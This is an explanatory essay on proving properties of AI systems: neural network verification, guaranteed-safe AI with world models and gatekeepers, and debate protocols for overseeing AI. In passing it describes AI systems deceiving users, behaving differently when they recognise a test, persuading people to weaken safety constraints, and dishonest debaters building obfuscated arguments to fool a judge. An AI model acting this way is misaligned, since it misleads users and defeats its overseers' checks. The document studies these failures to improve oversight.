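|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
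| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For image classifiers, researchers usually prove robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. They prove this because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Each proof covers only one picture and those very close to it, so it doesn't guarantee anything about other photographs.

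The sentence classifiers are meant to recognise when someone asks whether a chatbot is human, or asks it for medical advice. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies the list. To allow for different wording, researchers generate variations of a sentence and draw a box around the resulting numbers. They then try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but this was false in 662 of 1,080 cases. Even where it is true, somebody could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

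VGG16 has been the largest network in the competition since it was added in 2022, but some of its problems allow a change to only one pixel. Kimi K2, an open language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Language models are also transformers, which can be hard to verify even when small. The researchers who supplied the vision transformers in the table deliberately kept them to about 70,000 parameters, and the networks were still hard to verify.

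Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Classifiers trained only for accuracy correctly label more than 95 per cent of a standard set of small images. One classifier in the competition labelled 83.5 per cent correctly and was provably robust to tiny changes on 66 per cent. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large labelled 57 per cent correctly and was provably robust to them on 35 per cent.

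The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a required counterexample. Most of these answers came from an unfinished tool, but NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. A reported counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. When a tool reports that a property is proved, the organisers have nothing to check unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, for example, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, far more than the winner. ACT may be better at these problems, but a false result would be hard to expose, because the researchers who supplied the problems had already removed those for which they could find counterexamples.

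Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs in mathematics. They also have to deal with rounding, because a tool may prove that a network has a property in exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its results. An answer very close to the limit can then fall on either side of it.

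### Can understanding a network shorten the proof?

A tool that calculates ranges doesn't need any account of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether such an account, which mechanistic interpretability tries to provide, would help. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, which in the main case had four numbers with 64 possible values each. They then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

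The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64^4 (about 17 million) lists of four numbers. This gives the exact accuracy, which was close to 100 per cent, and requires no understanding of the network. But for lists of 20 numbers, it would take about 10^36 runs.

To get a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues used their finding that the networks give most weight to the largest number in the list and then copy it. This let them group the lists and consider only the worst case in each group, so the work was roughly proportional to 64^3 instead of 64^4. This proof guaranteed an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Even shorter proofs, which replaced parts of the calculation with simpler approximations, guaranteed about 80 per cent at best.

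The guarantee falls for much the same reason as in the two-neuron example. Each approximation leaves a small error, and a proof has to allow for all the errors pushing the answer in the wrong direction. In the actual network the errors mostly cancel out, but nobody had an explanation of the cancellation that was short enough to use in the proof. Christiano's heuristic arguments are meant to take account of such cancellation without proving it. Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations of a network led to tighter bounds, so a proof's length and the tightness of its bound can be used to test how good an explanation is.

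In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later extended the method to other small networks, which combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. A threefold saving is modest, and the task has only 14,400 possible inputs. But they couldn't get any useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations were incomplete.

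*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers models up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model's predicted next word, or piece of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. At the main size of change tested, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. These certificates aren't proofs in the strict sense, because they depend on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54 per cent of the samples, but some of those certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 produced no known errors in 450 tests, though the tests searched only some of the possible changes.

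### Programs that come with proofs

People can't yet prove much about a large language model, but they can ask one for an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification. They can then check the proof without trusting the model, as mathematicians do with AlphaProof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected about 12,500 specifications to test whether language models can write programs and prove that they meet a specification. Existing models produced a program with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds many of the steps automatically. The figure was 44 per cent for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent for Lean. Most of these programs were short. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models could prove a little over a third of the theorems behind FSCQ,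 a verified file system. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to the proofs of the seL4 microkernel.

Models have improved since 2025, so these figures probably understate what they can now do. If models could write a proof as long as seL4's, they could do most of the work that took Klein and colleagues 11 person-years on the parts of the proof specific to seL4. If proofs took less human work, they could also cover more of the surrounding code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. But these studies measure how often a model succeeds when given a specification, not how much work it takes to verify a complete system.

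AI-written software can also be reliable without a proof. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from its developers' instructions. The organisers found no incorrect answers from Vibecheck and at least one from the winner. For many purposes, thorough testing of that kind may be enough, and it takes much less work than a proof.

Writing the specification has taken less work than the proof. For seL4, the abstract specification took about four person-months and the proof took 20 person-years. But as proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. Suppose someone asks a model for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, forgetting to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and proving that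 it does is very easy.

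## Could alignment be specified precisely enough to be proved?

To rule out the sorting program that always returns an empty list, a specification must also require that the output hold the same items as the input. Even this needs care. If "the same items" means only that every value in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an item. A proper specification has two conditions:

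1. No item in the output is greater than the one after it.
2. Every value occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

For any list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions, so a program that meets them cannot give a wrong answer. But it could still take a century to finish, or email the list to a stranger before sorting it. Programmers rarely write down requirements that rule out such behavior, because an ordinary sorting program doesn't tend to exploit gaps in its specification.

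### Defining deception

Take the requirement "the assistant never deceives its user". Suppose the assistant sells used cars, and a user asks whether a car has ever been in an accident. It has, but the assistant replies that the car passed an inspection last month, which is true.

A rule against false statements would allow this reply but forbid the assistant to write fiction. A rule against causing false beliefs would forbid the reply, along with many honest answers, because users sometimes misread them. It would also forbid telling a child that the Earth is a sphere, which is slightly false because the Earth bulges at the equator.

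Most people would say that the assistant deceives the user if it acts in order to give her a false belief. To prove that it never does so, someone would have to define at least four things:

1. The possible states of the world. These must include everything the assistant might talk about, such as the car's history, or nobody could say which beliefs are false.
2. The dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. Here the actions are sentences, so the dynamics include how a person reacts to what she reads.
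3. Belief. A designer might define the user's beliefs as the answers she would give to a questionnaire, but the assistant could then coach her on those questions and mislead her about everything else.
4. Intent. One possible definition is that the assistant intended to mislead the user if it would have replied differently had the reply not affected her belief. To test this, researchers would need to know what causes the network to choose one reply over another.

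The specification might then be that the assistant never makes the user more confident of a false claim by giving a reply it would not have given if the reply had left her confidence unchanged. This is only as precise as the definitions of its terms. It also does not rule out misleading replies that the assistant gives because training rewarded them, without predicting their effect on anyone.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

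In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a general way to organise precise definitions of safety. They want developers to supply a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. They argue that testing can't provide the same assurance, because testers can miss failures and a system might behave differently when it recognises a test.

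A simple guarantee of this kind looks like this:

For every w in W: P(τ satisfies φ | π, w) ≥ 1 − ε

In words, in every world that the model allows, the system meets the specification with probability at least 1 − ε. Imagine a warehouse robot that shares the floor with people:

- π is the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions from what it has observed. The robot drives at 1 metre per second and starts to brake when its sensor detects a person within 1.3 metres.
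- W is the set of worlds in the model. The model doesn't predict where a person will walk, but allows every path on which she moves at no more than 2 metres per second.
- τ is the trajectory, everything that happens during one run.
- φ is the specification, that the robot never touches a person while it is moving.
- ε is the greatest probability of failure that the guarantee permits.

The robot takes half a second to stop. In that time it travels 0.25 metres and the person covers at most 1 metre, so together they can't close a gap of 1.3 metres. If the sensor always works, the robot meets the specification in every world in W and ε is 0. If, in the model, the sensor misses someone in at most one run in a million, ε is one in a million.

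The example treats its two kinds of uncertainty differently. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, so the model gives that a probability. They can't put a sensible probability on each path a person might take, so the guarantee has to hold for every path. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

Dalrymple and colleagues' own definition is more general than this formula. A specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that score. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to an encoding of everything people might want in every context. Verifiers have eleven grades, ranging from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three give what they count as strong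 guarantees.

The verifier can check a system's outputs, such as a plan or a piece of code, instead of the system itself. Developers could therefore use a network far too large for existing verification tools, provided that a separate program, called a gatekeeper, blocked any output without a valid proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in an appendix, but they call the definition only a starting point and don't claim to have solved the problem of specification. The definition gives each outcome a numerical value and uses a default value to represent what would be normal in the circumstances. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose an assistant recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another would have left her at 0.9. The same bad advice counts as harm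 if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.3, so the result depends on a default that somebody has to choose.

### Does a proof about a model protect anyone?

Andrew Dickson has argued that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. NASA's engineers verified software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program's design contained no errors. The proof didn't cover the Martian atmosphere or a short circuit in the computer.

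Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats people worry about most. He thinks that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the body's roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Predicting the virus's effects would also require knowing the body's starting condition in great detail, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise compared the proposals about dangerous DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

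Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. The warehouse robot's model is of this kind, and it contains no information about anybody's brain because it doesn't need any. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a more cautious backup system when the two don't match.

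A sound overapproximation, meaning a model that allows for everything that could happen, works well where people know a simple limit that holds, such as a maximum walking speed. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what an unfamiliar virus can do. The model would have to include deadly effects for almost any new genetic sequence, so a verifier would have to reject nearly all of them, including new medicines. Human psychology poses the same problem, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anybody would construct a sound overapproximation of it. If the model allows any sentence to make a user believe anything, no reply can pass a test for deception.

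Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that this is unfair to the 2024 paper, which requires a limit on the probability of failure. He is right about that paper, though Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made stronger claims in 2023 about what an AI could not do, however intelligent it was.

A small limit still gives little assurance if the model is likely to be wrong, a problem Dalrymple and colleagues discuss in a footnote. Suppose the model goes wrong with probability at most δ at each step. A policy that is certain to be safe in the model will then be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. With hourly steps and a δ of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 98 per cent over a day but less than 0.02 per cent over a year. The true probability could be much higher, since a system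 may stay safe when its model is wrong, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

Ammann therefore suggests proving safety over short periods and then checking again, or proving only that the backup system could still recover control. This suits a robot better than a product like leaded petrol, whose harms took decades to appear. Estimating δ would also require observation, and there would be little data for a system unlike any that people have run before.

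### The same dispute in 1979 and 1988

Computer scientists debated most of this before anyone applied it to AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because their colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use the theorem in their own work. They thought nobody would do that for a proof about a computer program, with its thousands of tedious lines, so such a proof would inspire little confidence.

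Proof assistants have mostly answered this complaint. A small program checks the proof about the seL4 kernel, so the checking doesn't depend on people being willing to read it. Another argument by De Millo and his co-authors has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other, and that step can't itself be formal.

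The philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is abstract. But he argued that a program running on a machine is a physical process, and that people can learn only from experience how a physical process will turn out. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn the article as irresponsible and dangerous.

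Fetzer was right about the principle. An attacker can sometimes change data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing an adjacent row, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have broken into verified systems by exploiting hardware in this way. But Fetzer's argument gives much less reason to avoid verification than he seemed to think. Engineers can prove that a program works if the processor follows its instructions, then test the processor, and the same tests will support proofs about thousands of other programs.

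Dickson's main objection is the same as Fetzer's, but applied to the whole environment instead of the processor. In both cases, the value of the proof depends on how well people have tested its assumptions. Manufacturers have made billions of processors and know a great deal about how they fail, but nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people.

### Who checks the specification?

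The informal step that De Millo and his co-authors described suggests a further objection. If a proof is only as good as its specification, somebody should verify the specification. But the standard they judge it by might also be wrong, so it would need checking against another standard, and so on forever.

This argument fails as a general objection to specifications, because it would also mean that nobody could know whether Levent Alpöge's Lean code was about the Riemann hypothesis. The people who audited that code ended the regress with a short statement that experts could read and recognise. Stopping there is sensible whenever people can judge the specification more reliably than the thing it describes. They can do this for sorting, where a specification with two conditions may cover hundreds of lines of code.

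People can also test a specification by looking for the simplest thing that meets it, which in the sorting example soon leads to the empty list. They can try to prove consequences it should have, such as that sorting an already sorted list changes nothing. That property follows from the two conditions given above, but not from "the output is in ascending order" alone. Two groups can also write specifications separately and examine cases where the specifications conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by criticising specifications and finding such cases.

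All these tests rely on somebody recognising a bad result. Everyone can see that an empty list is wrong, but if an assistant misled people so skilfully that no reviewer noticed, the reviewers could study the case and conclude that the specification was fine. The regress objection is therefore strongest where people can't judge outcomes, which is also where alignment researchers most want a proof.

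A specification can be easy to judge even when the actions that satisfy it are not. For example, a beginner who can't follow a grandmaster's game can still state exactly what checkmate is. But nobody has yet found a definition of deception, or of doing what the user intends, that is as clear and complete as the definition of checkmate.

### Informal ideas that people have made precise

Before the 1930s, mathematicians spoke informally of calculations that a person could carry out by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. Alonzo Church made this idea precise with the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing then proved that the three definitions describe the same functions.

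Nobody can prove that these are also the functions people had in mind, because the original idea was informal. But people who start from such different places are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance, and no convincing counterexample has appeared in ninety years. Agreement was not enough for Gödel, who rejected Church's definition when he first heard it. Turing convinced him by analysing what a human clerk can do with a pencil, a limited number of symbols and a limited number of states of mind.

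Alignment researchers could try something similar by asking separate groups to define deception and comparing the definitions on hard cases. They should expect less agreement, because people already agreed on what counted as a calculation but disagree about whether a tactful silence is deceptive.

Cryptography is a closer precedent because its definitions have to withstand intelligent opponents. One might call a cipher secure if nobody can recover the message without the key, but a cipher that hid only half of every message would pass. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed that an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message should be able to work out nothing about the original that she couldn't have worked out without it. Their definition is equivalent to a game:

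1. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
2. She receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random.
3. She guesses which one it is.

Suppose an attacker chooses two messages, is shown the encryption of one of them, and has to guess which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. This definition implies that a secure public-key cipher has to use randomness. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt a message, so if a cipher always encrypted the same message in the same way, the attacker could encrypt both of her messages and see which result matched.

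But real attackers can do more than eavesdrop. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that if a server returned an error when a decrypted message was in the wrong format, an attacker could decrypt a message she had intercepted by sending the server about a million altered messages and noting which ones caused errors. A stronger definition covers this by letting the attacker ask for the decryption of any message except the one she is trying to read. It still leaves out attackers who measure how long a computer takes to decrypt something or how much power it uses.

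Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised cryptographers' confidence in their security proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). Some of the proofs were wrong. Cryptographers relied for years on a 1994 security proof for a method called OAEP before Victor Shoup found a gap in it, which others repaired for the most important case. Other proofs are valid but too weak to be useful. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who breaks a cipher in T steps can solve a hard mathematical problem in 2^30 × T steps. If that problem takes 2^80 steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the cipher takes at least 2^50 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in about two weeks.

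A faulty proof can also make a design worse. The designer of HMQV, a key-exchange protocol, left out a check on users' keys because his proof seemed to show it was unnecessary. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and described attacks that the check would have prevented.

These are good reasons to distrust the phrase "provably secure", but they don't make the definitions useless. Because the proof was of a definite statement, Menezes could show that it failed. Theorists had published the stronger definition of secure encryption by 1991, seven years before Bleichenbacher's attack persuaded many engineers that they needed it. So careful people can sometimes find the flaw in a definition before an attacker does. But cryptographers also learned a lot from broken systems, and could replace a broken cipher afterwards.

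### Definitions that survive optimisation

John Wentworth calls the kind of definition alignment needs a "true name", meaning a mathematical definition that captures an idea so well that it still works when something optimises hard against it. Most measures stop working under such optimisation. Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

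Wentworth's examples include mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a system must not leak a secret number, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If its designers require only that the output be uncorrelated with the secret, the system could output the secret's square. The correlation is exactly zero, since −1 and 1 give the same output, but anyone who sees a 0 knows the secret is 0. The mutual information between the secret and the output is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the secret. If the designers had required zero mutual information, no observer could have learned anything about the secret from the output.

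So some definitions still work under optimisation, which is a good reason to look for better ones. But a true name covers only what the designers included in their model. If they measured only the mutual information between the secret and the text on the screen, the system could still leak the secret through its response times.

Wentworth hopes to find true names for ideas such as agency and human values. The successful examples are encouraging, but most of them concern ideas about information and calculation that turned out to have a simple mathematical core. It is much less clear that human values have one.

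### Human values or narrow constraints

With a complete specification of human values and a verifier for it, developers could let a very capable system act freely and know that they would approve of the results. One approach is to infer people's values from their behaviour, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that behaviour usually fits many different sets of values, even with unlimited data. Someone who always takes the fastest train to work may want to arrive early or may just dislike trains. An AI system that guessed wrong might find her an even earlier train when she would rather have worked from home. People also disagree with one another, so somebody would have to decide whose values to specify.

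Narrow constraints are much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a permitted area. A synthesiser that made only sequences on an approved list would not need a simulation of the human body. It would only have to compare each requested sequence with the list, though biologists would still have to decide what to put on it.

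Each constraint blocks only some ways of doing harm. Instead of tampering with the synthesiser, a system with bad aims could persuade a biologist to change the list. Developers would have to think of every important route in advance, and a system more capable than they are might find ones they missed. Still, narrow constraints could do more than prevent particular harms. If a chip reliably stops when its time runs out, developers have a better chance of surviving a mistake and learning from it, which the argument from missing feedback assumes they can't do.

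The largest public test of the guaranteed-safe approach, the Safeguarded AI programme, has also become narrower. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began it in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

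In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. He later became ARIA's technical adviser on the programme, and Ammann took over as director.

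The revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million intended for the specialised AI into open-source tools for modelling and verification. Ammann thinks international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to say whether it has worked.

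ARIA changed direction mainly because AI had advanced faster than it expected, not because anyone had tried and failed to specify safe behaviour, so the change is weak evidence about whether such a specification is possible. Ammann expects that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and assumptions will become the main things people have to trust. She is funding tools to help people write and audit them, and research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

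In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Its designers would have to specify which messages may pass and what an attacker can do, but could leave belief, intent and harm undefined.

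## Could a check weaker than proof be enough?

A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system deceives people has to define deception, which the designers of a firewall don't need to do. Some researchers have therefore looked for checks that need neither a complete specification nor a proof that somebody can read line by line. They model these checks on the interactive proof, in which a verifier questions an expert she has no reason to trust.

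### A coin toss that the expert can't see

In graph theory, a graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and two separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other, because the triangles aren't connected to each other.

An expert, whom computer scientists call the prover, can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. It is harder to show that they are not. Two graphs of 20 points have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible relabellings, and nobody knows whether every pair of different graphs has a short proof that they differ. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes a way round this:

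1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She rejects his claim if he is wrong, and otherwise tosses the coin again.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a capable prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the graph he sees is equally likely to have come from either, so a prover who falsely claims they differ can only guess. He passes each round with probability one half, and all of 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

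A weak checker can therefore verify a claim that she could not establish alone. She doesn't need to know how the prover tells the graphs apart, because she checks his answers against her own coin tosses. But the record of their exchange can't give anyone else the same confidence, because the two could have agreed on the tosses beforehand. By contrast, anyone with a Lean file can run the check again.

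The method depends on the verifier asking random questions. Rao points out that if the prover could predict every question, he could write out the whole conversation in advance, and it would be an ordinary proof. With random questions, a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

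### Two liars are better than one

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 OpenAI paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes something similar for questions that people ask in ordinary language. Two AI systems would each answer a question and then take turns arguing, and a human judge would pick the winner. Training would reward each system only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

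One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge doesn't want to test 100 numbers, so Alice has to split her total and Bob chooses which part to dispute:

1. Alice says that 15 of the primes are at most 50 and 11 are above it. Bob disputes the 11.
2. She says that 6 of those are between 51 and 75, and 5 are between 76 and 100. Bob disputes the 5.
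3. She puts 2 between 76 and 88, and 3 between 89 and 100. Bob disputes the 3.
4. She puts 1 between 89 and 94, and 2 between 95 and 100. Bob disputes the 2.
5. She puts 1 between 95 and 97, and 1 between 98 and 100. Bob disputes the last of these.
6. Alice has to name the prime, and says 99. The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11.

The totals have to add up, so a debater who lies about the whole must also lie about some part. With numbers up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough to get down to a single number, and the judge would test only that one. Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

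An informal debate would work in much the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI system writes a long piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function gives the wrong result. The first system cites the documentation of a library the function uses, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

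The judge may have to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debater who writes out every step of a calculation, where each step combines two earlier results by a simple rule. The opponent points to a step that he says is wrong. If the calculation has a million steps, the judge needs 20 bits (zeros and ones) to identify that step, and three more for its result and two inputs. The judge can therefore decide the debate by reading 23 bits, provided that the opponent can always find the mistake.

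### When nobody can find the mistake

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people played the debaters, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters had many tricks, and the researchers found rules against several of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, once the debater knew which meaning would help. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no record of the later debate.

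They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong somewhere, although neither can say where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

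1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor of X or above.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that line 1 or line 2 is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the secret factors. If he challenges one at random, his opponent splits that range in two and he faces the same problem again. Carlos Simpson was in much the same position when he challenged Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, because he had a counterexample but could not say which step of the proof was wrong.

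The dishonest debater can make the same complaint, saying that the honest debater's proof of the quick test must also contain an error that she can't locate. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that something in it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably tell the two arguments apart in this case, because the proof about the test is so much easier than factoring. They couldn't find any such difference in their physics debates.

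They describe a simple way for a dishonest debater to build such an argument. She picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She asserts it, then does the same with many other claims. If her answer is wrong, she soon has a collection of plausible falsehoods that together imply almost anything she likes.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who examines one random step per debate needs about 3,000 debates for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error. The debaters can't write everything out either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an argument is short in a form an AI system can follow, the version a person could follow may be too long for the system to produce.

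### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper, no longer requires the honest debater to find the mistake. It has four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
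4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one simple enough for a human judge to decide.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong. How much she gains or loses depends on the size of the error. Nobody has established the truth until the last round, so the scoring compares Bob's new estimates with his previous one.

Suppose Alice's argument depends on ten claims all being true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. For simplicity, let the judge settle whichever claim Alice picks. If she says 90 per cent is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. Once in ten she will pick the false claim and lose 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

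Now suppose that all ten are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. Alice can say that any of them is too low and gain 0.1 each time. She gains only a little by being honest, and would gain less in an argument with more steps. She does better if her claim requires only that more than half of the ten be true. To maintain that her claim is false, Bob has to expect at least five of the ten to be false, so his estimate for at least one of them must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

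Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 10 when Alice needs all ten claims and 2 when she needs most of them. The number of debates needed to detect the reward for honesty in training grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels of splitting. Over five levels, that is on the order of 100,000 debates when ρ is 10 and 32 when ρ is 2.

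They prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can earn a definite reward against any Bob. They also prove that some Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward close to zero without using much more computation than she does. If Alice's argument isn't stable, she loses even when she is right, so the method errs on the side of rejecting good arguments.

The new protocol tends to reject formal proofs, among other arguments, because one bad step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence, as most scientific claims do. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is independent, which is difficult because, as in Bowkis and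 colleagues' example, ten papers can share an assumption.

The theorem also requires an honest Alice to know the right answer to every smaller claim that could come up. Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, and Irving expects the protocol to fail if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob. Bob's computing allowance in the proof grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could carry it out. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds him.

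The July 2026 version of the paper says that an earlier version defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and that three of the present authors found and fixed the error. The original proof behind this method for catching bad arguments was therefore flawed, and they found the flaw through ordinary mathematical criticism.

Beth Barnes admired the work but told Brown-Cohen and Irving that it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem. She had wanted a way to accept long, honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. Refusing to trust either kind was always a safe option. The new protocol accepts some of the honest arguments, but nobody knows how many important questions have arguments of that kind.

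### What happens with real judges

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues reported one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate needs some evidence of this kind.

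*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) recorded what human judges believed before they saw a debate, so that answers they already knew wouldn't count as gains from it. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A change that large would be unlikely if debate made no difference (p = 0.028).

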